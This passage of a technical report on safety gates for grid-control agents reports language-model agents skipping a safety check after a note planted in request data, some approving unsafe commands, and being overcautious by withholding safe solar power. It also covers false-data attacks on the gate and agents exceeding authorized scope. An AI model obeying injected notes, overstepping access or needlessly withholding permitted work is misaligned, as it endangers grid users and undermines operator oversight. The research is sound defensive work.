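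An accurate meter reading does not show whether the twin predicts the voltage rise from a command correctly. Suppose the true and metered voltages are both 1.030, but a wrong line record makes the twin predict a rise of 0.014 when the real rise would be 0.022. The check predicts 1.044 and passes the command, but the voltage would reach 1.052. The gate therefore applies half the change first. The twin predicts a rise of 0.007 for this step, but the meter shows about 0.011, so the gate stops at a true voltage of 1.041. A constant meter error does not affect this comparison because it shifts the readings before and after the step equally.

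A smaller trial is safer but reveals less. The random error of a single reading in the study is typically 0.001, so the difference between two readings has a typical error of about 0.0014. A trial of half the change produces the discrepancy of 0.004, nearly three times that error. A trial of a quarter of the change would produce a discrepancy of 0.002, which could easily be chance. Xia's gate uses half the change if the readings leave enough room for a rise 1.5 times the prediction, and a quarter otherwise.

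Xia also derives a bound on how large a violation the meter check can miss. Let $v$ be the true voltage at a checked meter before the command, $v^+$ the voltage after it and $\Delta v$ the true rise. If the meter's error is $e$, then $v=y-e$. If the true rise exceeds the predicted one by at most $\eta$ and the command passes the check, then

$$v^+=v+\Delta v\le (y-e)+(\Delta\hat v+\eta)\le V^{\max}+\tau-e+\eta.$$

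If the tolerance is zero, the meter reads 0.003 too low and the twin underpredicts the rise by 0.001, the voltage can reach 1.054 undetected. The bound holds however wrong the state estimate is, provided that the meter reading does not depend on the corrupted data or records and that the twin's error stays within $\eta$. It applies only where there is a checked meter, and it grows with the errors of the meter and the twin.

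Meter errors also make the gate refuse safe commands. If a command would raise the voltage to 1.048 and the meter reads 0.003 too high, the gate computes 1.051 and refuses.

### Results on a simulated network

Xia used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard research model of a distribution line and its branches, and added 26 solar plants with a total capacity of 8.13 MW. Each of the 1,654 cases is a midday snapshot in which two to five curtailed plants ask to export more. The program adjusted the requests so that each would bring the highest voltage close to the limit. Safe requests would bring it to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

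The operator's twin was a separate model from the simulated grid that determined which requests were actually unsafe. The gate could therefore make mistakes because of errors in its data or model, which was not possible in Rafy's main experiment. But both of Xia's models ran in the same simulation program, OpenDSS, so the test could not reveal errors in OpenDSS. The test also used no real equipment and covered only one network in steady state, with all the requests coming from plants beyond the same voltage regulator.

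In the main attack, the adversary controls everything the solar plants report and knows the operator's model and measurements, but cannot alter readings from the substation or the smart meters. The assumption that an attacker could control the solar data has some basis. In 2025 the security company Forescout announced 46 vulnerabilities in products from three of the ten leading inverter vendors, and said some of the flaws might let attackers take over inverters (*Vedere Labs Uncovers Severe Systemic Security Risks in Global Solar Power Infrastructure*, 2025).

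The table compares the ordinary gate with several ways of adding a check. Each gate that reads meters reads four of them.

| Gate | Unsafe commands approved under false solar data | Safe commands refused with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| AC twin with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, plus a second request to the solar plants for their voltages | 94% | 3% |
| Twin, plus a comparison of smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
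| Twin, plus the limit recomputed from smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Twin, plus a partial trial of the command | 94% | 3% |
| Twin, plus the recomputed limit and the trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the plants again is almost useless because the attacker can repeat the same false values. Comparing smart meter readings with the estimate works better, but a bias that can hide a violation may be no larger than ordinary meter error. Recomputing the limit from the meter readings avoids this problem. The choice of meters also matters, because unsafe approvals rose from 3.2 to 15 percent when the gate chose them by estimated voltage instead of predicted rise.

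The partial trial is meant to catch errors in the records. It hardly helps against false data, because the network still responds as the twin predicts and only the twin's starting voltage is wrong.

The drawback is that the gate refuses 22 percent of safe commands instead of 3 percent. The study included only commands within 1 percent of the limit. Without the trial, the gate refused 56 percent of the safe commands that would end within 0.25 percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those between 0.75 and 1 percent from it. Refusals would be much rarer on a network where most requests leave more room. Better meters would also reduce them. When Xia lowered the meters' constant error from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, refusals without the trial fell from 36 to 9 percent, and unsafe approvals fell from 4.0 to 1.4 percent.

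Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe commands that the complete gate approved from 19 to 0.2 percent. But it also raised the share of safe commands the gate refused from 11 to 37 percent, because each additional meter adds a reading that an error could push past the limit.

### The same readings inside the state estimator

An engineer might reasonably ask why the gate doesn't give the smart-meter readings to the state estimator, whose job is to combine measurements. Xia compared the two approaches using the same four meters. To make the comparison fair, Xia first set each gate to refuse about 10 percent of safe commands on one half of the cases, and then measured its performance on the other half. The gate that recomputes the limit approved 8.4 percent of unsafe commands under false data, and the gate that relies on the augmented estimator approved 31.9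 percent. (The 8.4 percent is higher than the 3.2 percent in the table because the matched setting is more lenient.)

The estimator does worse than the direct check because its result is a compromise among all the readings. The four correct readings are combined with a large number of false ones that have a similar stated accuracy, so at the typical metered point they removed only about 16 percent of the false shift in voltage. The direct check stops the command if even one reading is above the limit.

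The estimator can do nearly as well if it gives much less weight to all data from the solar plants. It then approved 10.4 percent, which is not a statistically clear difference from 8.4 percent. But someone has to decide in advance which data to distrust and by how much. When only one group of plants sent false data, the reweighted estimator approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe commands than the direct check, probably because correct data from the other plants helped expose the false readings. An operator who knows that most of the data are correct may therefore prefer the estimator.

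### Attacks aimed at the new gate

The attacker in these tests was trying to deceive the ordinary gate. Xia also tested an attacker who knew each gate's rules and which meters the gate would read, but not what the readings would be. This attacker controlled the same solar data as before. For the final comparison, Xia used 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

An early version of the gate predicted the voltage rise partly from the output that the plants reported, and the attack chosen for it got 87 percent of unsafe commands through. In terms of the bound above, the attacker had made $\eta$ large. Xia then changed the gate to predict the rise from the operator's own export caps, which made almost no difference when the data were correct.

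With this change, the attack chosen for the gate got 20 percent of unsafe commands through, compared with 11 percent on the same cases for an attack chosen for the ordinary gate. The estimator with the added meter readings approved 78 percent under the attack chosen for it, and the reweighted estimator approved 36 percent. Most of the violations the new gate missed were small. Of the 39 commands that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 percent, it approved 1.7 percent on average over repeated draws of the meter errors, while the estimator with the added readings approved 43 percent.

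For an operator who expects a well-informed attacker, 20 percent is a better guide than 3.1 percent, but it may still be too low because the attacker chose from 18 prepared candidates per case, and a wider search could find a worse one. Xia had also predicted that at least 90 percent of these attacks would shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2 percent, but only 71 percent did.

### Errors in the records

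Wrong records can lead both the agent and the gate to err, even without an attacker. The most harmful error in the study was a wrong phase label. Electricity comes in three phases on separate wires, and a small solar plant usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire.

| Error | Unsafe commands approved by the ordinary gate | By the gate with meters and a trial |
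|---|---|---|
| Solar plant recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60 percent higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |

Phase errors persist partly because the operator looks up each smart meter's phase in the same records. The meter measures independently of the twin, but the gate interprets its reading with the same wrong phase label. Recomputing the limit alone reduced unsafe approvals from 42 to 28 percent, and adding the trial reduced them to 12 percent. Most of the trials that missed an error used only a quarter of the change.

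The ordinary tests for bad data were enough to prevent unsafe approvals when the errors were larger. When the records gave the wrong position for the switches that connect a section of the network, the ordinary gate approved no unsafe commands, but it also refused every safe one and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records.

Establishing that the meters' data travels by an independent route can be just as hard. In December 2025, attackers cut communication between at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and their distribution operators, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In a parallel attack, they shut down a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces their access back to a private mobile data network whose settings let any device on it communicate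 with any other. A survey found that this arrangement is common in Poland. CERT Polska doesn't mention falsified measurements. But if smart meters and solar plants both sent their data over such a network, one intruder might be able to reach both, and the gate's second source would not be independent.

Gathering the extra evidence also takes time. Xia estimates that on-demand meter readings take minutes, and a trial needs readings before and after. The method is therefore less suited to emergencies than to decisions such as raising an export cap, where a delay means losing some solar energy.

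### Language models as the agent

None of the results so far depend on who proposes the command. In November 2026, Xia used three language models from one developer as the agent: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could run the state estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and try part of the command. They then approved the request in full or in part, rejected it or passed it to a person. Xia expected them to fail the same way as the ordinary gate, because their tools gave them the same false estimate.

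When the data was false, a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. The AI models read smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of cases, usually noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests led to a violation, though with a sample of that size, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

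The models could skip the check, however, and some did after reading a note in the request data that verification was unnecessary. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, none of them where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Wrong phase labels led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus.

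Xia also put the gate's rules in the models' instructions. The violations under wrong phase labels then changed to one, four and two, differences that could easily be chance. The written rules were simpler than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed them exactly still let six of the 23 through. When Xia applied the actual gate to the decisions the models had made without it, the gate removed seven violations and added none.

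The models were also more cautious than the gate. When the data were correct and the requests safe, they released 68 to 76 percent of the solar power the plants had asked for, while the trusting script with the gate behind it released 96 percent. A careful agent therefore holds back some power that would be safe to release, and adding the gate does not recover it.

In a second trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version they could use it or ignore it, and in the other the grid carried out only commands that the gate had verified. When use was voluntary, Haiku used the gate in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations with voluntary use and 12 with mandatory use, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences were again within the range of chance. Nearly all the violations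 came from wrong phase labels that the gate had missed, so a more careful agent would have prevented few of them.

The requirement makes a large difference for an agent that never checks. A script that ignored the gate caused 72 violations when using the gate was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, although it also released no power when the gate was mandatory. We can't tell from the trials how often other agents would behave like this script, because they covered one family of models, with tools that Xia designed and about 50 cases per condition. The attackers also did not adapt to the models' habits, and a note written with those habits in mind might lead a model to skip the check far more often.

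## How large must the safety margins be, and what do they cost?

Independent meters improve the gate's evidence, but their readings contain errors, as do the loads and line ratings in the twin. The gate therefore needs a safety margin, a distance from each limit that allows for error. A margin that is too small lets through commands that overload equipment, while one that is too large blocks commands the grid needs.

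### An error budget for one command

The simplest margin is a round number, such as 10 percent of the rating. In the three-bus grid, this would cap the predicted flow on each line at 90 MW. With a load of 90 MW, the gate would release the command to open line 1–3 whether the measurements were one minute old or ten minutes old.

An error budget instead lists the errors that could bring the line closer to its limit and gives each an allowance:

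| Source of error | Allowance on lines 1–2 and 2–3 | Evidence for the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Load measurement, 3 percent | 2.7 MW | Meter calibration records |
| Load growth, 2 MW a minute for one minute | 2 MW | The fastest rises in past load data |
| Line rating, 5 percent | 5 MW | Temperature forecasts compared with measured temperatures |
| Total | 9.7 MW | |

The rating error lowers the usable limit from 100 to 95 MW, and the other two raise the possible flow from 90 to 94.7 MW, so the command passes. If the data are two minutes old, the possible flow is 96.7 MW and the gate blocks the command.

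The gate can accept data up to 69 seconds old for this command, compared with five minutes when load growth was the only error. With the delays assumed earlier and a state estimator that runs every five minutes, only about one command in six would take effect in time. Running the estimator every minute would raise the share to almost nine in ten. The rating accounts for more than half of the margin, so better rating data would help most.

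A margin compensates poorly for physics that the gate's model omits. In the earlier example, the DC gate would need a 14 MW margin to cover the extra current from reactive power. That margin would waste capacity wherever reactive power is low, and the gate would still not detect the low voltage at bus 3.

### Adding worst cases or combining probabilities

The budget above assumes that every error reaches its bound at the same moment. If $f$ is the predicted flow, $R$ the listed rating and $E_i$ the largest value of error $i$ in megawatts, the worst-case rule is

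$$f+\sum_i E_i\le R.$$

The statistical alternative accepts a small probability $\epsilon$ that the limit is broken. Engineers call this a chance constraint. If $e_i$ is the actual value of error $i$, the rule is

$$\Pr\Big(f+\sum_i e_i\le R\Big)\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

As *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units* explains, a single linear constraint of this type becomes much simpler when the errors follow a known distribution. *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units* (2025) uses the inverse of that distribution to do this. For independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and a combined average of $\mu$, the rule becomes

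$$f+\mu+z\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\le R,$$

where $z$ is 2.33 for a risk of 1 percent and 3.09 for 0.1 percent.

Suppose each allowance in the budget is three standard deviations. The table shows the command with two-minute-old data under different assumptions. The load growth allowance for this command is 4 MW.

| Assumption | Margin | Flow plus margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error at its bound | 11.7 MW | 101.7 MW | Refuse |
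| Load growth at its bound, the other two errors independent | 9.7 MW | 99.7 MW | Release |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.5 between the other two | 10.8 MW | 100.8 MW | Refuse |
| All three errors independent, with averages of zero | 6.9 MW | 96.9 MW | Release |

The last row is hard to defend in the morning, when load rises almost everywhere, so average growth is not zero. The correlation in the third row could come from hot weather, which raises air-conditioning demand and lowers line ratings.

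The worst-case rule doesn't assume that errors are independent, but its guarantee fails if an error exceeds its assumed bound, for example if a meter is off by 10 percent instead of 3. The rule can also be wasteful, because ten independent errors of up to 1 MW each add up to 10 MW, while combining them statistically gives only about 3 MW. *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty* (2025), which applies chance constraints to line ratings that vary with the weather, describes worst-case decisions as often overly conservative and its own decisions as "provably safe with the required probability". That proof holds only if the assumed distribution is right.

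The margin needed for rare events depends heavily on that distribution. In the second row of the table, the two random errors have a combined standard deviation of about 1.9 MW. If they are normally distributed, limiting the risk to 0.1 percent requires a margin of about 6 MW for them. If engineers know only the average and the standard deviation, the multiplier on the standard deviation rises from 3.09 to $\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$, or about 32, and the margin rises to about 60 MW. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) takes an intermediate approach and models the errors as a weighted mixture of several distributions, which can be lopsided or have more extreme values than a single normal curve. No reasonable margin covers the sudden loss of a line or power station, so the gate still needs an N-1 check.

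The risk also adds up over limits and commands. *Inverse Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses a separate chance constraint for each generator and each line, as is common. The 14-bus grid has 25 of these constraints, so a 1 percent risk on each could mean a risk of up to 25 percent that at least one limit is broken. To keep the total within 1 percent whatever the correlations, each constraint would have to allow only 0.04 percent, which makes the margins about 44 percent larger. An agent that acts every five minutes also issues about 105,000 commands a year. If every command used its full margin, a 0.1 percent risk per command would mean about 105 violations a year. Most commands leave more room than that, but a target such as "99.9 percent safe" means little unless it specifies what the percentage applies to, such as each limit or each command.

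### Margins from recorded errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without assuming a distribution. Suppose the operator has recorded, for 199 past commands, how far the true flow exceeded the predicted one. The gate uses the second-largest of these errors as its margin. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance that it is among the two largest of all 200 is 2 in 200, so the margin is too small at most 1 percent of the time. Lowering the risk to 0.1 percent would require at least 999 records.

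*Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (2026) tests this approach on 132 real-time outcomes not used to set the margins. Under the original generation schedule, the worst overload was about 15 percent above the line's limit. After a new dispatch with margins for each line, all lines stayed within their limits in 131 cases, and the one overload was below 0.3 percent. The target for each margin was only 90 percent, but the results were better because an error larger than the margin doesn't overload a line that has spare capacity.

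The cost of the new dispatch was "modest", according to the study. The test used separate margins for each line because margins meant to hold on all lines at once could leave few or no feasible schedules. Even if the 132 cases were independent, one failure among them is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 percent.

Conformal prediction depends on new errors resembling the recorded ones, and it can miss its target when they do not. This happened in *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks the claims of AI agents managing an energy system. With a target of 5 percent for false alarms, it wrongly flagged 5.07 percent of true claims when no false claims were circulating, but 16.74 percent of true claims made at the same time as false ones. A grid gate's margins could similarly hold on ordinary days and fail during a disturbance.

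A gate that replaces the commands it rejects needs a safety margin for the replacements as well as for the original commands. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), the gate is a trained classifier, and its margin is the distance between a command's score and the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". In the paper's analysis, a violation can occur if the classifier accepts an unsafe command, or if it rejects a command and the gate then generates an unsafe replacement. The classifier checks only the original command, so a wider margin makes it less likely to accept an unsafe command but does not verify the replacement.

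### Fixed margins in Xia's tests

Xia also tested the ordinary gate with fixed margins of 0.5 and 1 percent, which lowered its voltage limit from 1.05 times nominal to 1.045 and 1.04, respectively.

| | No margin | 0.5% margin | 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands approved, false data from all solar plants | 95% | 71% | 22% |
| Unsafe commands approved, false data only from the plants making the request | 39% | 0% | 0% |
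| Unsafe commands approved, plant recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| Unsafe commands approved, wrong impedance, inverter setting or regulator position | 12–24% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe commands refused, correct data | 3% | 51% | 100% |

The margins worked well against mistakes in the records. The error from a wrong impedance does not depend on the margin, so a large enough margin covers it. But an attacker who knows the margin can choose false data that lower the estimate by slightly more than the margin covers. The tests for bad data limit how far the attacker can lower it, which is probably why the 1 percent margin still stopped most of the attacks.

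The refusals in the last row result almost entirely from how *Agreement Is Not Assurance* constructs its cases. Its safe commands would end evenly spread between 1.04 and 1.0495, so even a gate with perfect predictions would refuse about 47 percent of them with the smaller margin and all of them with the larger one. These refusal rates do not carry over to ordinary operation. If safe commands ended evenly spread between 1.00 and 1.05, the same gate would refuse about 10 percent with the smaller margin and about 20 percent with the larger one. The actual rate depends on how close to the limits an operator runs the network, which the study does not measure.

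Rafy's mismatch experiment gives a rough idea of how much a safety margin would restrict operation on a transmission grid. A 20 percent margin on every rating would have prevented all the overloads that the gate approved when the true ratings were 20 percent lower than it assumed. But 159 of the 1,000 trials started from a state outside those lower limits. If the original ratings were correct, a gate with this margin would treat about 16 percent of healthy states as violations. In those states, it would refuse every command that did not bring the grid back within the reduced limits in one step.

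### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Rafy notes that wider margins trade fewer unsafe approvals for more false rejections. How much of one is worth how much of the other depends on the harm each causes. Let $p$ be the probability that a command is unsafe, $H_u$ the harm from releasing it if it is, and $H_r$ the harm from refusing it if it is safe. Releasing the command does less harm on average when

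$$p<\frac{H_r}{H_r+H_u}.$$

Suppose the agent issues a command to open line 1–3 for routine maintenance. Postponing the work would cost $5,000, and an overload that blacks out bus 3 would cost $5 million. The gate should release the command only if the risk of that overload is below about 0.1 percent, which requires a margin of about 6 MW if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9 MW. Now suppose firefighters need the same line switched off because a fire has reached it. If refusing would do as much harm as the blackout, the threshold is 50 percent and the margin falls to zero.

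Nobody can estimate these harms precisely for every command, but an operator could sort commands into a few classes, such as routine switching, urgent switching and emergency action, and give each class its own margin. The agent must not choose the class, because an attacker could then have every command labelled urgent.

A margin can also block a command that would relieve an emergency. In the earlier example, with line 1–3 out and a load of 110 MW, suppose the agent proposes to cut 12 MW, which would bring the other two lines down to 98 MW. That is within their rating, but the 9.7 MW margin lowers the gate's limit to 90.3 MW, so the gate rejects the command and the lines stay at 110 MW. The agent would have to cut almost 20 MW for the gate to approve it. The gate should therefore waive the margin for commands that clearly reduce an existing overload, or at least not require them to restore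 all of it in one step.

False rejections matter even when each one does little harm. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's 288 daily commands are unsafe and the gate stops them all, but refuses 5 percent of the safe ones. It would refuse about 3 unsafe and 14 safe commands a day, so roughly five in six refusals would be mistakes. Operators who see this every day may start treating refusals as a nuisance. Malik describes methods that pursue only safety as "overly conservative" on simulated grids.

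### Margins that operators already use

Transmission providers already hold back some capacity when they calculate how much they can still sell on a path between two areas. This transmission reliability margin allows for uncertain load forecasts, changes in the network and power that takes unexpected routes. If a path can carry 1,000 MW, customers have reserved 700 MW and the margin is 50 MW, the provider can sell another 250 MW, ignoring other set-asides. Because the margin applies to a whole path and to sales made in advance, it doesn't replace a gate's margin for each line. A gate that added it to its own error budget could count the same uncertainty twice.

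Line ratings often contain a less visible margin. An overhead line's rating usually depends on how hot the line may get, and a traditional static rating assumes bad weather throughout the year or season. If the wind is constant and sunshine is ignored, the current that heats a line to its maximum temperature $T_{\max}$ when the air is at $T_{\text{air}}$ is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{T_{\max}-T_{\text{air}}}.$$

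The table applies this to a line with a maximum temperature of 75 °C and a static rating of 100 MW, based on air at 40 °C.

| Air temperature | Approximate true rating |
|---|---|
| 10 °C | 136 MW |
| 30 °C | 113 MW |
| 40 °C | 100 MW |
| 45 °C | 93 MW |

Even with no other errors, a gate that uses the static rating refuses some safe commands and approves some unsafe ones. At 10 °C it refuses a safe command that would put 110 MW on the line, and at 45 °C it approves an unsafe one that would put 95 MW on it. Changing the margin would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, while basing the rating on the actual temperature reduces both.

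In the United States, FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881, requires transmission providers to adjust their line ratings to the air temperature. Hourly ratings must cover the next ten days and seasonal ratings must cover later periods, according to a presentation by PJM's Nice (2026). On 4 March 2026, PJM became the first grid operator to implement the rule, with hourly forecasts for 47 weather regions.

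Other grid operators are taking longer than PJM. The compliance deadline was July 2025, but FERC has granted many extensions, Utility Dive reported after PJM's switch. At that time, the Southwest Power Pool planned to start on 1 September 2026, and the operators in New England and California in mid-December. MISO did not expect to comply fully until the end of 2028, and New York also has until then. A gate's developers will therefore find different kinds of ratings in different regions for several more years.

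PJM cites research for the US Department of Energy in which cold and windy weather raised line capacity by 10 to 40 percent. PJM's new ratings capture only part of this gain because they adjust for air temperature but not wind. In June 2024, FERC proposed a further rule that would take wind and sunshine into account.

Adjusted ratings remove some of the hidden margin, so the gate has to allow explicitly for forecast errors. In the example above, a forecast of 30 °C when the air is actually 35 °C overstates the rating by about 6 percent. The gate also has to check the ratings for the whole time a line will be open. If it opens line 1–3 at eight in the morning for six hours of work, the remaining lines must be able to carry the load at their afternoon ratings.

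### Setting the margin and revising it

Rafy calls the trade-off an operating-policy decision, which suggests that the grid operator should make it rather than the agent's developers. Several groups have to supply the numbers. The line's owner knows how uncertain its rating is, the staff who maintain the meters and the twin know the errors in those, and control-room engineers can judge how fast load may rise and what harm a refusal would do. The operator's management should then approve the accepted risk in writing. Neither the agent nor its vendor should be able to change the margin, because a vendor has a reason to reduce it if its product looks better when fewer commands are refused.

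The operator can use the gate's log to revise the margins later by comparing predicted and measured flows for each released command. This works without an overload, because a prediction that is 8 MW too low is just as informative on a half-loaded line. Where possible, the operator should also record whether refused commands would have been safe, for example by rerunning the check later with complete data. If most of them would have been safe by a wide margin, some allowance is probably too large.

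The adjustment can be automatic. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which is about control systems in general, proposes a filter that continually changes the threshold at which a safer controller takes over, to account for errors in its predictions. A simple version for the three-bus gate would update the margin $m$ after each command:

$$m_{\text{new}}=m+\gamma\,(\text{miss}-\epsilon).$$

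Here $\text{miss}$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. With $\gamma=1$ MW and a target of 1 percent, each miss widens the margin by 0.99 MW and each success narrows it by 0.01 MW. In the long run, about one error in a hundred exceeds the margin.

But the margin would also shrink by 3 MW over 300 quiet commands, or about a day, and could be too small when a storm arrives. The records over-represent quiet conditions because the gate refuses many of the commands that would have shown how the twin performs near the limits. A cautious operator could let the software widen the margin automatically but require an engineer's approval to narrow it. The engineer should base that approval on data from stressed conditions, such as past disturbances replayed through the current twin. After a change to the network model, the meters or the protection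 settings, the old errors may no longer be representative, so the operator should return to the wider margin until enough new records exist.

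## What happens when the gate refuses, fails or is bypassed?

Safety margins affect only the commands that the gate examines. TwinGridShield's proof assumes that every command passes through the gate and that the equipment executes only what the gate releases, a condition computer security researchers call complete mediation. No grid fully meets this condition, because relays, automatic generation control and operators all act without going through the gate. It is more realistic to require that the learned agent can change the grid only through the gate. The twin can then model the automatic controls, and the gate can use measurements to account for what operators have done.

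### Closing the other routes to the equipment

In the three-bus grid, the breaker on line 1–3 might accept commands from the control centre, from a maintenance laptop in the substation and from its manufacturer's remote connection. Rafy gives the agent no credentials for the equipment, but an agent that can run programs on the control-centre computer may be able to use that computer's access. In a real design, the agent should therefore run on a separate machine that can reach the equipment only through the gate. Written instructions can't replace this separation. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their authorized scope.

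Devices also need a way to recognize commands that the gate has released. The gate can attach a digital signature, a code computed from the command with a secret key that only the gate holds. The device, or a small gateway in front of it, then rejects any command without a valid signature. Operators need separate keys so that they can still act when the gate is down.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access into the network. New remote connections should go through the operator's existing controlled entry point. A vendor's connection can stay closed except during agreed maintenance, when the agent should have no authority over the equipment.

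The same guidance notes that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices themselves. A learned controller inside a voltage regulator could change the regulator's position without sending a command through the gate. The guidance advises operators to demand details of such features and the contractual right to switch them off.

Operators can look for forgotten routes by checking each breaker movement against records of gate releases, operator commands, relay operations and maintenance. A movement that matches none of these suggests an unlisted route, although the check finds it only after the breaker has moved.

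### Why older protocols make this hard

Many devices cannot check a signature. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) dates the Modbus protocol to 1979 and DNP3 to 1990, and notes that the network version of Modbus has no authentication. A device using that version cannot distinguish a command released by the gate from any other well-formed command. In a report on a 2014 demonstration, EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, called DNP3 the protocol most widely used by North American utilities.

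Secure versions of these protocols let a device check that a command came from a holder of the right key and that nobody altered it on the way. They have existed for more than two decades, but many operators still use versions without basic authentication, according to CISA guidance that MeriTalk covered in February 2026.

DNP3's secure version also doesn't let a substation verify which user sent a command. An earlier edition tried to authenticate individual users, but the control-centre computer had to know every user's key and could therefore impersonate any of them. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (2019) explains that the substation only ever authenticated the computer, and that the protocol's technical committee decided to drop the feature. If the agent and the operators both send commands through that computer, the substation cannot distinguish their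 commands. The gate would have to sit between the computer and the substation, or send its commands over a separate connection with its own key. The DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* lists a sixth version of the security features among recent and current developments.

CISA's interviews with operators help explain the slow adoption. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the original, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Operators also feared that an expired certificate, the digital document that confirms who owns a key, could cause a device to drop a critical safety message. Checking signatures also takes time, and some substation protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

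A cheaper option is to keep the old device and put a gateway in front of it that checks signatures and passes valid commands on in the old protocol. But anything connected between the gateway and the breaker can still operate the breaker, so the gateway should be as close to the equipment as possible, in a locked cabinet.

### Who is responsible for the command?

A valid signature shows which machine sent a command, but not who allowed it. Morrison and Whiteside (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, propose a "Command Authority Envelope" that would accompany each agent command. It contains the agent's identity, the person on whose behalf it acts, a specific grant of authority, a named human's approval and an audit record. What a command needs depends on its risk class:

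| | Observe (reading data) | Adjust (a change within a pre-approved range) | State-change (such as operating a breaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Required | Required | Required |
| Responsible person | Optional | Required | Required |
| Specific grant | Optional | Required | Required |
| Human approval | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Audit record | Required | Required | Required |

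The grant has to name the agent, the equipment, the type of command and an expiry time, as in "Agent A may change the output of generator 1 until 18:00". The human approval covers one exact command and works only once. The checkpoint that verifies the envelope must keep a list of used approvals that survives a restart, since a power cut would otherwise make them valid again.

The draft also covers commands whose outcome is unknown, which a simple yes-or-no gate misses. If the communication link fails after the checkpoint sends the command to open line 1–3, the breaker may or may not have opened, so the checkpoint must record the outcome as unresolved. It may not settle the question by asking the agent, and a second attempt needs a new human approval.

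Opening a line is always a State-change, so an agent under this scheme could never switch lines unattended. It could only adjust equipment within ranges a person had approved in advance. This rules out most of the fast, unplanned switching that unattended agents might be useful for.

The gate still needs its physical check, because an envelope can be valid for a command that overloads a line. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge that a compromised agent with a valid grant can issue any command the grant covers.

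The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It has no standing as a standard. The IETF's page for the July version, Morrison (2026), lists it as an individual draft with no assigned publication stream. According to the August version, which expires in March 2027, no interoperable implementations exist.

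### Should a safety command depend on trust?

Sharif's rival proposal is also an individual Internet-Draft. It gives each agent a trust level from L0 (unverified) to L4 (which requires keys held in secure hardware). A gateway rejects safety-critical commands from any agent below L4. In one example, the gateway stops an L1 agent from opening a safety relief valve.

Morrison and Whiteside object that this puts an identity check in the path of a safety function. If the identity system breaks down, the plant may lose a protective action when it is most needed. Their own scheme "fails closed on authority, never on safety", meaning it refuses unverified agent commands but may never block an emergency shutdown or a relay that acts on its own criteria.

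The objection is convincing for relays. A relay clears a short circuit in tens of milliseconds. Sharif requires a failed gateway to block all traffic and allows a backup 100 milliseconds to take over, so a trip signal that had to pass through the gateway could arrive too late. Sharif also requires a bypass, but staff must activate it with a physical key and could not do so in time.

The drafts differ less on a learned agent that proposes emergency load shedding. Sharif's would probably require L4 trust, and Morrison and Whiteside's would require human approval because disconnecting customers means operating breakers. Under either draft, the command could be blocked if the identity system failed. The grid therefore shouldn't depend on the agent as its last line of defence, and automatic relays still have to disconnect load when the frequency falls too far.

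### When doing nothing is unsafe

When TwinGridShield refuses a command, a line that is already overloaded stays overloaded. In the earlier example with line 1–3 out and a load of 110 MW, it refused a 5 MW load cut that would have eased the overload. The same rule can also block a complete solution that takes two commands.

Suppose line 1–3 of the three-bus grid is out of service and the load at bus 3 is 130 MW. Lines 1–2 and 2–3 each carry 130 MW against a rating of 100 MW. A hydro plant at bus 3 can add 15 MW, and the gate's load-shedding budget is 20 MW. Using only the hydro plant would reduce the flow on each line to 115 MW, and only shedding load would reduce it to 110 MW, so both lines would still be overloaded. Doing both would reduce it to 95 MW, but TwinGridShield refuses whichever command comes first, so the agent never proposes the other.

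Rafy's gate tests even the command to do nothing, and at 130 MW that command fails too. A refusal then leaves the grid in a state that the gate classifies as unsafe.

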